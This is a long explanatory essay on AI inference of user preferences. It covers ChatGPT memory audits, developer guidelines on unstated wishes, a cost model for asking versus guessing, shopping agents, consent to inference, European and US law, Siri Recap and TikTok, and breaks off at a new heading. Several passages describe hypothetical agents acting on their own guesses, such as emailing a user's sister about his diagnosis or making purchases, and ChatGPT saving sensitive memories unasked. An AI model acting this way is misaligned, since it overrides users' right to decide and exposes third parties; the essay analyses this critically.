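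To find out who had initiated each memory, the researchers searched the user's preceding message for words such as "remember", "store" and "add to memory". Only 84 messages, or 4%, contained such a request. This method misses requests that are phrased differently. For example, someone who writes "from now on, answer in French" presumably expects ChatGPT to keep doing so. The search words they list are also all English, although 30 of the 65 people mainly used other languages.

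Zaman and Hoque addressed the language problem in a larger audit of 766 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched for requests in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for typing errors, and found that requests preceded 4.6% of memory entries. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella apparently used the same 766 donors but had a language model label the memories, and found signs of a request in only 0.6%. The share depends on the method, but ChatGPT initiated at least 95% of memories in every count. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in June that saved memories had "relied on strong cues", such as an instruction to remember a trip.

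For the 52% figure, Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o check each memory for seven kinds of mental state, including desires, emotions and beliefs. Desires, which covered any preference, wish or goal, were by far the most common. They appeared in 73% of the psychological memories, or about 38% of all memories, while emotions appeared in about 7% of all memories. The researchers' examples range from a user who felt lonely to one who compared their hair to a basket of bananas. "Psychological insights" therefore includes much that most people wouldn't consider intimate. Garimella found that about 65% of memories held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how someone works.

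Most of the memories are mundane, but some could do harm. Garimella also found lists of psychiatric drugs with doses, and a database password. More than one in four users had memories that included notes about other people. A child or former partner who appears in such a note has no obvious way to find out.

### Whether the memories are true

Neither headline figure measures accuracy, because a note can be true or false whether the user dictated it or the software wrote it without being asked.

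Dash and colleagues tested whether memories matched what people had typed. They report that 84% were directly grounded in users' own words, but by their definition this figure is the average share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's messages and earlier memories. The memory "User hates Nirvana" would score well against a message from someone who loves the band. Because earlier memories count too, one mistaken memory can raise the score of the next.

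In their other, more informative test, GPT-4o compared each memory with the user's history and judged that 77% repeated or paraphrased something the user had written. Another 14% followed logically from the history, 5% had weak support and 4% had none. Some of the unsupported memories may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't have access to. ChatGPT wrote one of the weakly supported memories, "User likes Nirvana", after someone asked for bands like Nirvana. That inference is probably right, but the person might have been making a playlist for a friend.

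Nobody asked the users whether the memories were true. A memory can match the chat and still be wrong about the person, because people ask questions for their parents, invent characters and try out opinions. It can also be out of date. In OpenAI's example, someone who mentions being in Singapore still gets suggestions for restaurants there after flying home, which dreaming is meant to fix. The company's tests check whether ChatGPT correctly applies what it remembers, which doesn't establish that the person still wants it applied.

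Audits can make the same mistake as the chatbot. Zaman and Hoque told their labelling model to assume that anyone who mentioned a symptom was describing their own health, unless the person said otherwise. They report health disclosures in 41% of memory entries, compared with 21% of conversations. Yet their risk scores put 82% of the entries in a category defined as containing no personal health data, so that category must include at least 1,608 of the 2,899 reported disclosures. Many of these may be mentions of age or occupation, which made up most of the reported disclosures.

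They also conclude that memory turns passing symptoms into permanent traits. Their examples show that this can happen, as when one entry recorded that the user "experiences" a cough and an evening fever, with no date. But the totals don't suggest that the riskiest material is more likely to be saved, since 3.6% of conversations and 3.6% of memory entries received high risk scores.

All three analyses concern the older saved notes. Repeating them on the newer system may be impossible because, as far as Zaman and Hoque know, the data users can export no longer contains memory entries. None of the three measured how memories changed ChatGPT's answers. Garimella proposes testing this by giving the chatbot invented profiles and comparing its replies to identical questions.

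### Developers' rules on unstated wishes

A chatbot that took every request literally would be tiresome. Someone who asks for help with one error in a program presumably wants the whole program to work, though she may not want the chatbot to rewrite it. Developers publish rules on how far their models should go beyond what a user asks for.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company intends Claude to behave and is used directly in training. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to people's underlying goals and unstated standards. Claude should also respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview and care about their long-term well-being. These aims can conflict. If a user who has often said she wants to save money asks for help choosing an expensive holiday, she might on reflection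 prefer to stay at home, but she still has the right to choose the holiday.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the October version, OpenAI (2025) warns of an assistant that responds to "clean up my desktop" by deleting all the files. It says the assistant should identify which actions depend on assumptions about what the user intends, and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. In ordinary conversation, the assistant should generally attempt an answer and say what further information would help, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, and the summary of changes in its *Model Release Notes* mentions false premises and conversations with teenagers, but not when to ask clarifying questions.

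Anthropic lists autonomy among the things Claude should weigh when helping someone. In its explanation of the Model Spec, OpenAI instead uses autonomy to justify having models follow a chain of command, which includes users' instructions, rather than pursue the models' own view of what benefits humanity.

Developers treat sensitive guesses about users separately. Under Claude's constitution, Claude should adjust its answers if there are signs that a user is a child, but should not assume a user's age from inconclusive evidence. OpenAI's documentation in January 2026 said that ChatGPT was trained not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless users asked. Dash and colleagues nevertheless found health information in the memories of 35% of participants. OpenAI's current help page says only that sensitive information can appear in memory if users share it.

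OpenAI's 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, called a system card, distinguishes between two kinds of inference about a speaker from their voice. "Ungrounded inference" covers traits that nobody could determine from the audio alone, such as intelligence, religion, personality or sexual preference. "Sensitive trait attribution" covers traits that the audio might plausibly reveal, such as accent or nationality. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for ungrounded inference and to hedge its answers about sensitive traits, for example by saying that someone sounds as if they have a British accent. The share of requests the model handled correctly rose from 60% to 84%.

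That test measured how the model responded to questions about a speaker, not whether its guesses were right. It also didn't rule out that a voice influences other answers. For example, a model could decline to estimate a caller's education but still give her a simpler explanation because of how she speaks.

### Acting, stating the guess or asking

Suppose a woman once told a chatbot that she is vegetarian, and now wants a menu for eight dinner guests. The chatbot could plan a vegetarian meal without comment, plan one and mention the assumption so that she can correct it, or first ask whether her guests eat meat.

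A simple rule compares the first option with the last. Let *p* be the probability that the guess is right, *L* the loss if it is wrong, and *c* the cost of a question, including the user's time and irritation. Acting on the guess has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*, while asking costs *c*. So the chatbot should ask when:

(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*

The mouse and gaze signals described earlier had an accuracy of 0.64. If *p* is 0.64 and *c* is 1, asking is better than guessing once *L* exceeds 1/0.36, or about 2.8, so a wrong guess has to be nearly three times as bad as a question. If *p* were 0.95, it would have to be 20 times as bad.

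Stating the guess often falls between the two. Suppose that reading the chatbot's note costs the user 0.2, that she notices 80% of wrong guesses, and that correcting one costs 1. The expected cost is then 0.2 + (1 − *p*)(0.8 + 0.2*L*). With *p* still at 0.64, the best policy changes as the stakes rise:

| Loss from a wrong guess | Act | State the guess | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 1 |
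| 5 | 1.80 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.60 | 1.21 | 1 |

On these assumptions, stating the guess is the best option when *L* is between about 1.7 and 7.1. ChatGPT did this in OpenAI's Singapore example when it began its answer by listing the constraints it was working from. A user who no longer minded the heat could have corrected it in one line.

The rule depends on the chatbot's confidence being accurate. If the chatbot is 90% confident in a guess that has a 64% chance of being right, and *L* is 5, it calculates an expected loss of 0.5 instead of 1.8 and doesn't ask.

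It also assumes that the user's answer is correct. People misread questions, and the dinner host may not know that one guest is allergic to nuts. If answers are wrong with probability *e* and a wrong answer does as much damage as a wrong guess, asking is worthwhile only when (1 − *p* − *e*)*L* exceeds *c*. With *e* at 10%, the threshold rises from 2.8 to about 3.8.

Ten reasonable questions in a row may make someone give up on the task, so the burden of each question depends on how many came before it. But a single answer can also settle many later decisions, which makes asking more worthwhile. With *p* at 0.64 and *L* at only 0.5, a question isn't worth asking for one decision, since acting without asking has an expected loss of 0.18. If the answer would settle six such decisions, the expected loss is 1.08 and the question is worth asking. This is a good argument for memory, provided that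 the chatbot stores the user's answers and not its own guesses, because a wrong guess does harm every time the chatbot uses it.

The rule's most serious omission is that people can have a claim to be consulted even when the guess is right. A chatbot might predict with 99% confidence that a man will want to tell his sister about his diagnosis. If it emails her, he has still lost the chance to decide whether and how to tell her. A larger *L* can't represent this, because *L* applies only to wrong guesses. The rule would need a separate penalty for deciding on someone's behalf, which would apply even when *p* is 1.

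### Experiments with questions and histories

Models have tended to guess too early. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) had simulated users reveal complete instructions piece by piece. Across six kinds of task, models performed 39% worse on average than when they received everything at once. The models often filled in missing details to produce an early answer, then relied on that answer after the user had supplied more information.

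Training can make models more likely to ask questions. Chatbots usually learn from ratings of single replies, which favour an immediate answer over a question. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) instead simulated how the rest of a conversation would go after each possible reply, and rewarded replies that led to a better result. In a study with 201 people, the resulting model raised users' satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. This suggests that asking a good question can save time overall.

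A model also has to recognise when it needs to ask. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* by removing details from descriptions of software faults. Models performed up to 74% better when they interacted with a simulated user than when they worked alone. But they struggled to tell incomplete descriptions from complete ones, so they couldn't be relied on to ask at the right time.

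Inferring preferences from past conversations has proved difficult as well. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) contains conversations with 1,000 simulated users who mostly reveal their preferences indirectly. Leading models of the time were only 37% to 48% accurate when they had to use those preferences. A small model trained for the task reached 55% using a short written memory instead of the full history, so a compact profile can work as well as rereading everything.

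These models are now a year or more old, and newer ones would probably do better. The histories and most of the conversations were also simulated, so researchers knew what each user wanted, which they didn't in the memory audits. But real people may not have a definite preference or answer questions about it patiently, as simulated users always do.

### Agents that can buy and send things

When a chatbot guesses wrong about a dinner menu, the host loses a minute if she reads the menu before shopping, but more if the chatbot has already ordered the food. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Release Notes*, OpenAI made its "proactive personal assistants", called dots, available worldwide to Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers on 2 December 2026. Fortune reported that month that dots can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects.

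Stating the guess works much less well for such actions, because it relies on the user noticing a mistake before it does harm. She can't correct an email that her employer has already read. If an agent mentions its assumption only after acting, the harm is nearly the same as if it had said nothing. The agent can keep most of the benefit by showing her a draft or a full shopping basket before acting, but that is in effect asking her.

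Suppose a dot is 95% sure that its user wants her usual hotel, and that interrupting her costs the equivalent of $2. If a wrong guess would waste $400 on a non-refundable booking, the expected loss is $20, so the dot should ask. If the booking can be cancelled for $5, the expected loss is 25 cents and the dot can go ahead. Choosing options that the user can undo is therefore a partial substitute for asking. Claude's constitution similarly encourages Claude to avoid needless waiting on long tasks by making its choices clear and reversible, and says a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action.

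Asking the user questions also causes more problems with agents, because people use agents so that they don't have to be there. A question at midnight may hold up a task until morning. And if an agent requests approval for every small step, its user may start approving without reading.

Dots can pay with a card that the user has added to a digital wallet. OpenAI warns in its release notes that "approval alone doesn't confirm an order" and tells users to check the merchant's confirmation. A user may therefore have agreed to a purchase that never went through. Her approval also covers only the details she saw. If the agent took her address from an old memory, she may approve the right coat at the right price and have it sent to her former flat.

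## Consent to data and consent to inference

When people let an app read their photos or calendar, they see the request for data but not what the software concludes from the data, so they agree to something they haven't seen. Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, showed people the conclusions and then asked how they felt about sharing the data.

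### What Priva-See inferred from people's phones

The researchers built an app called Priva-See and paid 465 American adults $15 each to run it on their own phones. It read the phone's current location and up to 10 photos, 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, and 5,000 contacts. When choosing photos, it favoured screenshots and images in folders with names such as "private" or "secret".

Language models then searched the data for sensitive matters such as illness, politics and relationships, and picked five conclusions from a longer list that seemed sensitive, specific and likely to be right. Participants rated how accurate each conclusion was and how comfortable they were with it, then did the same for the model's reasoning. In one case, the model found a calendar entry celebrating two months on Concerta, a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and correctly concluded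 that the phone's owner had ADHD. The entry is a passive signal because its author presumably wrote it as a personal note, not to tell an app about a diagnosis.

Participants rated 49% of the conclusions as accurate and another 17% as somewhat accurate. They rated 31% as somewhat or extremely inaccurate.

Some of these conclusions were easy to get right. About 24% concerned "you or someone close to you", and a statement like "You or someone close to you has a connection to the Jewish community" is true of many Americans. The researchers didn't test how often participants would have accepted conclusions drawn from a stranger's phone, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy came from the data.

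Radway and colleagues compare their results with an earlier finding that large data brokers were right about people's age group and gender only 24% of the time. But the brokers had to answer a set question about everyone, while Priva-See could choose what to guess about each person. The researchers also call their accuracy a lower bound, because companies have more data and computing power. Companies probably would do better on any given question, but one that needs to know whether each user is pregnant can't switch to an easier topic, so it may be less accurate overall.

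A third of the errors involved income. The models often inferred that people were rich because they lived in a rich area, and the study had recruited unusually many people on low incomes. Another 19% of the errors were about timing, such as treating a past involvement as current. In 12%, the conclusion was true of someone else. For example, Priva-See inferred a participant's connection to a horse from photos that showed the participant's daughter.

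### How seeing the conclusions changed people's minds

Before and after using Priva-See, participants rated on a five-point scale how comfortable they would be giving a social media app each kind of access. Comfort fell for all four. The table, calculated from the researchers' statistical model, shows the change for a participant with average views of Priva-See's conclusions:

| Kind of access | Change in the odds of a higher comfort rating |
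|---|---|
| Photos | −68% |
| Calendar | −56% |
| Location | −52% |
| Contacts | −40% |

For photos, someone who had a 50% chance of being at least somewhat comfortable before the study had a 24% chance afterwards.

Radway and colleagues report that comfort with sharing data fell most among people who found the conclusions both accurate and uncomfortable, but their results support only the link to discomfort. People who were less comfortable with the conclusions became significantly less willing to share all four kinds of data, while accuracy made no significant difference for photos, calendars or location. Accuracy did make a significant difference for contacts, but something probably went wrong in fitting that model, because its margins of error are about fifty times narrower than those for the other three even though the same people answered all four questions.

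Participants were comfortable with 66% of the accurate conclusions but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. When an accurate conclusion made them uncomfortable, it was usually because the subject was private. One person objected to an inference about addiction recovery because it could expose people they knew. People also objected to errors that could hurt them, though one was happy for others to think they had a high income.

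In their written answers, 52% of participants said they would change how they grant permissions and 28% said they wouldn't. But more participants mentioned a better understanding of what the data contained (21.5%) than of what software could infer (14%). Someone who had forgotten a photo of their bank card would have had a reason to share less even if no model had inferred anything from it.

The study also had no control group, and half an hour of questions about privacy might make anyone more cautious. Participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and nobody checked whether they later changed the permissions on their phones. About half of the eligible people declined to take part, so the most cautious may be missing from the sample.

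### Agreeing to share and agreeing to the conclusion

Despite these limits, the study shows why permission to read data is a poor guide to which inferences people accept. All the participants had let the app read their phones, and the researchers had warned them that it might draw sensitive conclusions. Many were still uncomfortable with some of the conclusions they saw. A person can agree to share a photo of herself at the beach without agreeing to let an app estimate her weight, her income or whether she is lonely from it.

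A user can also consent to an inference but not to the use of the data behind it. The woman who watched the bread video may be glad for the app to infer that she likes baking, but not want it to read her messages to do so.

Radway and colleagues recommend that phones ask separately for access to data and for permission to infer sensitive traits. They also suggest showing people, before they decide, examples of what an app could infer. This would help with obvious cases, such as inferring someone's home address from their location.

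A consent requirement would be harder to apply to everything a model might conclude. A company can't list every conclusion in advance, because neither it nor the user knows what ten thousand calendar entries will reveal when combined. Asking about each conclusion as it arises would tire users, and the question can be as intrusive as the answer, because an app that asks "May we infer whether you are pregnant?" after someone searches for prenatal vitamins has already made the inference.

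Individual consent, however it is worded, also can't fully control these inferences, because the models behind them learn from other people's data. In 2014 the scholars Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum called this the "tyranny of the minority", meaning that once a few people disclose something, a company can infer it about everyone who resembles them. For example, Meta can still predict how someone would answer a survey on Facebook Reels if they refuse to take it.

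### Two accounts of what makes an inference acceptable

Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, gives consent a smaller role. She argues that people care less about keeping information secret than about having it flow in ways that fit the setting. The standard form of the theory describes a flow by whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. For example, when a patient tells her doctor in confidence about a miscarriage, the norms of medicine allow the doctor to tell a specialist but not the patient's employer.

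Such norms can be detailed. Six Colors' *Should your Apple Watch always be listening?* (2026) describes a gym where signs forbid live streaming and ask members who film their own exercises to keep others out of the picture. Members have agreed to be visible to the people around them, and filming would change who sees them and for how long.

An inference can break a norm even if nobody passes on the original data. When software infers a diagnosis from a calendar entry, the kind of information changes from an appointment to a medical condition. If the software belongs to an advertising company, the recipient and the terms change too. On this account, people expect a video app to suggest another baking video when a viewer finishes one. Using the finished video to guess whether she is depressed would need a separate justification, even if the guess were accurate and she had clicked "accept" on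 a long privacy policy.

The theory works less well where there are no settled norms, as with a chatbot that people use for recipes, legal problems and grief. It also risks approving whatever has become normal. To avoid this, Nissenbaum asks whether a new practice serves the purposes of the setting, such as healing in medicine. But people may disagree about the purpose of a video feed, and a company may claim the purpose is to keep people watching.

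In 2019 the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a right to reasonable inferences, which puts the burden on the company instead of the user. They argued that European law gives people more control over the data they provide than over what companies conclude from it. Their right would apply to high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, or that are hard to verify but feed into important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to explain three things:

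- why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference;
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision;
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could then challenge inferences they considered unreasonable.

Suppose a lender infers from someone's slow mouse movements that she is unsure of her finances. The lender would have to justify using mouse movements to judge borrowers at all, and then show that the method works. The third requirement would be hard for many emotion sensors to meet, because body signals are only weakly linked to feelings. Priva-See's guesses about people's income from their neighbourhoods might fail all three requirements.

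This approach doesn't depend on users reading anything, and it covers people who never had a chance to consent. But it does little about low-risk inferences, which include most of what a feed infers. A thousand individually harmless inferences about which videos hold someone's attention could affect how that person spends their evenings more than a single wrong credit score would, yet none might count as high-risk. The right also concerns only whether an inference is justified, so it doesn't help people who want to be consulted even when the inference is correct.

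### Friends also guess

People infer what others want all the time, and they generally don't think they need permission. A host who sees a guest shiver closes the window. She would find it odd if he first asked whether he could draw conclusions from her shivering. A friend who always has to be told what birthday present to buy seems inattentive.

The comparison is fair for much of what software does. Suggesting another baking video is like closing the window because the app uses what she did in front of it for a purpose she can recognise, and she can ignore the result. Requiring consent for each such guess would make software more formal than friends are.

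The comparison fails when the software can infer much more than the person realises. The guest knows the host can see her and roughly what he can tell from a shiver, so she can hide it if she wants to. Few people know what someone could learn from their mouse movements, and hardly anyone could control them for a whole evening. One Priva-See participant could easily follow how the app had reached its conclusions, but only after seeing them.

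A host also usually forgets the shiver and has no reason to sell it, whereas companies can keep what they learn and pass it on. Radway and colleagues describe Gravy Analytics, a company that US regulators sanctioned in 2024 for collecting and selling location data without people's consent, including data on visits to medical offices and places of worship. The following year, hackers stole terabytes of location data that the company had gathered through thousands of apps.

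People also watch themselves more carefully with a car salesman than with a friend, because the salesman profits from knowing how much they want the car. A shopping app profits from the same kind of knowledge, but it may sound like a friend, so users may be less careful with it.

Even among friends, some inferences are unacceptable. A guest may notice that her host looks tired but may not read his diary to find out why. Someone who guesses that a colleague is pregnant because she refused wine should keep the guess private. Human practice is therefore closer to contextual integrity than to a general freedom to infer, because it limits what evidence people may use and what they may do with their guesses.

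### What people say about emotion inference

Surveys have found little enthusiasm for software that detects emotions. In 2015 Andrew McStay, who studies emotion-sensing technology, surveyed 2,068 people in the UK. About half objected to emotion detection in any form. Another 31% accepted it if it didn't identify them, and only 8% accepted having emotional data linked to their identity.

Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues (2023) analysed written answers from 395 American adults about emotion-reading software at work. About a third saw no benefit to themselves. Around half were concerned about privacy, and about a third worried that the software would misread their feelings and employers would believe the results.

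These surveys mostly asked people to imagine a technology, so the answers may reflect a general distrust of employers or advertisers. In Priva-See, people judged actual conclusions and were comfortable with most of the accurate ones. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Priva-See's participants had volunteered their data and most of its conclusions were about facts such as where they lived, rather than what they felt. People may also reject a practice in general but accept most instances of it, as they do with advertising. The wording of a question about consent can therefore determine the answer as much as it does in questions about videos.

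### What European law covers

Legislators have mostly regulated kinds or uses of data, and few laws deal specifically with inferred preferences. The table shows which laws apply if a company links a signal to an identifiable person and uses it to infer what she feels or wants. Entries marked "probably" are interpretations of the legal definitions, not settled law.

| Law | Dwell time | Mouse movement | Pulse | Text |
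|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, general rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GDPR, sensitive data | If it reveals a listed trait | If it reveals a listed trait | Probably, as health data | If it reveals a listed trait |
| AI Act, emotion recognition | Probably not | Probably | Yes | No |
| Digital Services Act, feed without profiling | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US state laws on neural data | No | No | Probably not | No |
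| California, inferences in profiles | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The GDPR applies to any information about an identifiable person, including predictions about her preferences. But it doesn't always require consent. A company can sometimes rely on another legal ground, such as having legitimate interests that outweigh the person's.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets stricter rules for listed kinds of sensitive data, including health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. Companies may use these only with explicit consent or under a few other exceptions. In case C-184/20 (2022), the EU's Court of Justice decided that the stricter rules also cover sensitive facts that someone could infer. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare his interests, including his partner's name, for publication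 online. The declaration didn't mention his sexual orientation, but readers could deduce it from the name. The court held that publishing the name therefore counted as processing sensitive data.

The court went further in a 2023 case about Meta, saying that the stricter rules apply even if the revealed information is incorrect or the company was not trying to obtain it. In 2024 it also held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even if the customer may be buying for someone else. Priva-See's conclusions could therefore still fall under the rules even when they were wrong about whose illness or pregnancy a calendar referred to.

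If data counts as sensitive whenever it can reveal something sensitive, almost any data could qualify. Dwell time is only a number of seconds, but a viewer who lingers on videos about infertility may reveal something about their health. It is unclear how likely or how specific an inference has to be for the data behind it to count as sensitive.

On the other hand, the list leaves out much that people consider private, such as income, loneliness and emotions as such. Of the conclusions Priva-See produced, at most a fifth were about health, politics, religion or sexual orientation, not counting ethnic origin, while 17% were about people's finances. It seems right that a preference for baking videos gets no special protection, but a preference for gambling gets none either.

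### Emotion recognition under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals with inference more directly, defining an emotion recognition system as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. According to *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the Act's examples of emotions include excitement, satisfaction and amusement, but pain and fatigue don't count. Software that only detects smiles isn't covered unless someone uses them to infer a feeling.

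The type of signal matters as much as what is inferred from it. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines biometric data as personal data from technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Pulse and skin conductance clearly fit. Mouse movement probably does too, since the law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission's guidelines include keystroke patterns. Dwell time, or how long a page stays open, is more doubtful because it seems to be a fact about one visit rather than a characteristic of the person. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* explains that written text is excluded.

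These rules therefore cover a chatbot that infers loneliness from the sound of someone's voice, but not one that infers it from what she types. This distinction is hard to justify by how intrusive the inference is, because a year of typed conversations may reveal far more about someone's feelings than a wristband does.

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban also covers recruitment and admissions, and the medical exception doesn't extend to general monitoring for stress or burnout. The Act cites doubts about whether such systems work, as well as the imbalance of power in these settings. An employee who could lose her job can't easily refuse, and her consent doesn't lift the ban.

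It is less clear whether employers may infer intentions, such as a plan to resign, because the ban mentions only emotions. Freshfields reports that the Commission's guidelines extend it to intentions, while the Future of Privacy Forum considers the question open. This matters for inferring preferences because wanting to leave a job or buy a car is closer to an intention than to an emotion.

Emotion recognition is generally legal outside work and education, so a call centre may analyse customers' voices. The Act classifies such systems as high-risk, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed most of the resulting rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new starting date for these systems as 2 December 2027.

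The duty to tell people was not postponed. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the EU AI Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that anyone who uses an emotion recognition system must inform the people exposed to it, with exceptions for detecting and investigating crime. A shop that reads customers' faces to see who intends to buy must therefore tell them, but this rule doesn't require it to ask for their consent. A customer who objects may have no option except to leave. The GDPR may still require consent, and *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a practice the Act allows can be unlawful under other laws.

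### A feed without profiling

The Digital Services Act is the closest European law comes to a right to refuse preference inference. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer at least one version of each recommendation system that doesn't use profiling. Profiling, as the GDPR defines it, includes any automated use of personal data to predict someone's preferences, interests or behaviour, whether the data is dwell time, mouse movement, pulse or text.

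The law requires the option of a feed without profiling but doesn't make it the default. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep that feed once they had chosen it. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom had complained that the apps kept switching people back to the profiled one.

The choice is also crude, because a user can refuse profiling altogether but the rule doesn't entitle her to a feed that uses her survey answers and ignores her watch time. Many people might prefer such a feed to either a chronological list or one based on everything they do. A feed without profiling can still rank videos by how long other people watched them, so engagement may determine what she sees even after she opts out.

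The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to address addictive design, manipulative interfaces and unfair personalisation. The Commission scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026 in its work programme. The Act gives users no rights yet, because the European Parliament and member states must agree on a text after the Commission publishes the proposal. Its planned subjects concern what companies do to people more than which data they use. Such rules could apply to all four signals, depending on the final wording.

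### Neural data in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but several states have passed laws to protect neural data, which comes from measuring the nervous system. Colorado and California did so in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut in 2025.

State privacy laws define neural data differently, which affects the passive signals they cover. Connecticut covers only data from the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord). California also includes the peripheral nerves but excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. Montana excludes the physical effects of nervous activity, such as pupil dilation, movement and breathing rate. Colorado's rule applies only to data that a company uses, or intends to use, to identify someone.

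These laws would usually cover a headset that records brain activity, though Colorado's might not if the headset only estimates what its wearer likes. They probably wouldn't cover a pulse sensor, because it measures the heart and not the nerves that control it. Skin conductance is a harder case in California, since the sweat glands respond directly to peripheral nerves. The laws don't cover dwell time, mouse movement or text, even when a company uses them to infer the same thing it could infer from the headset's data.

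California's general privacy law takes the opposite approach. It defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone's preferences, psychological trends, attitudes and other characteristics. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers who ask for their data are entitled to see these inferences, including those the business generated itself. This right covers all four signals because it applies to inferences regardless of which sensor collected the data. But consumers have to request the inferences, and can do so only after the business has drawn them.

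### The people around an Apple Watch

All these rules work best for people who know they are using a service. Others appear in the data without having agreed to anything. In Priva-See, nearly 10% of the conclusions were about family members or relationships, and one revealed that a participant's sister-in-law, who hadn't installed the app, was pregnant.

Apple's Siri Recap, available in a test version on the newest Apple Watches, makes this problem much more common. It listens to conversations around the wearer and writes short summaries. Siri Recap doesn't infer what bystanders want, but someone could do so from the plans, tastes and worries that its summaries can contain.

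Apple has taken considerable care over the data. Siri Recap is off until the wearer turns it on, and the wearer can limit it to certain times and places. Apple says that the devices delete the audio after processing it and that the company can't read the summaries. A transcript shortened to less than half its original length goes to Apple's servers for summarising, and the servers don't keep it. Summaries don't label speakers, though they may include names that someone mentions. Siri Recap also prioritises conversations that the wearer takes part in.

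In *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says*, Cox (2026) found that this last safeguard often failed. While he sat typing in a café, his watch summarised the barista's conversations with other customers, including details he hadn't consciously heard, such as the city where someone's girlfriend's family lived. At home, it summarised his partner's therapy session. Cox had deliberately left the feature on all day, so his results may be worse than most users would get, but all-day use is one of the options Apple offers.

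The café example also shows a limit of the comparison with human listeners. Customers who talk at a counter accept that others may overhear them, but they don't expect a man in the corner who wasn't listening to receive a written summary of their conversation ten minutes later.

Apple's protections mainly keep the information from Apple, hackers and other apps. A bystander may care more about keeping it from the wearer, who could be her colleague, landlord or former husband. The wearer can read the summary, save it and export it to other apps. Encryption secures this flow of information but does not make it appropriate in Nissenbaum's sense.

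The summaries can also be wrong about people who will never see them. *I let Siri listen to my conversations for weeks* (2026), a CNN reporter's test republished by IT Brief New Zealand, describes a summary of a conversation with her husband that contained an error about a health matter. Another summary said that she was producing a musical, when a friend had been talking about an acquaintance. Apple's software removes signs of tone before it writes the summary, so a joke may well look like a serious statement. The wearer can correct such mistakes if he remembers the conversation, but the other speaker can't.

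Apple leaves it to wearers to consider the people around them. The CNN reporter usually asks for consent before recording, but found Siri Recap harder to explain because it produces neither a recording nor a transcript. The watch doesn't light up while it listens. It does play a chime, even in silent mode, to alert people nearby when the wearer uses Live Rewind, a related feature that shows the last 15 seconds of speech as text. A chime works for a feature triggered by a single button press, but would be little use for one that runs all day.

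American law is unsettled on this. In September, Lovejoy (2026) reported in *New Apple Watch features may require new legal precedent for privacy* that the features might conflict with privacy laws in several states. Many states require everyone in a conversation to agree before anyone records it. Apple can argue that Siri Recap makes no recording, but these laws exist to let people speak without someone secretly capturing their words, and a summary can defeat that purpose too. The setting also matters, because California's law protects confidential conversations, which would include a therapy session but perhaps not a chat across a café counter.

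*State Attorneys General Are Looking Into Apple Watch's Always Listening AI Features* (Cox, 2026) reports that New Hampshire's justice department said in December 2026 it was reviewing the features and had contacted Apple. Apple isn't initially offering them in the EU. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, but the Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that a home security camera filming a public street didn't qualify for the exemption, so a watch that listens in a café might not either.

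The AI Act's duty to inform wouldn't help these bystanders, because Siri Recap summarises words and doesn't infer emotions from voices. A right to reasonable inferences would help only if someone used a summary to make an important decision, such as an employer's choice of whom to promote.

The watch could summarise only the speech of people who had agreed, but it would then have to collect biometric data and identify speakers by voice, which Apple chose not to do. It could instead summarise only what the wearer says. That would protect bystanders much better, but the summary would leave out the friend's recommendation or the colleague's request that the wearer had turned the feature on to remember.

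## TikTok's "not interested" button and the weight of a stated refusal

TikTok users who dislike what the app has inferred about them can object with a "not interested" button, which appears when they press and hold on a video or open its "Share" menu. Pressing it is about as clear as a stated preference gets. But TikTok learns largely from behaviour, and in 2020 it told users that the best way to shape their feed was to "simply use and enjoy the app". The button is therefore a good test of what happens when users' stated preferences conflict with their behaviour.

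### A test with ninety automated accounts

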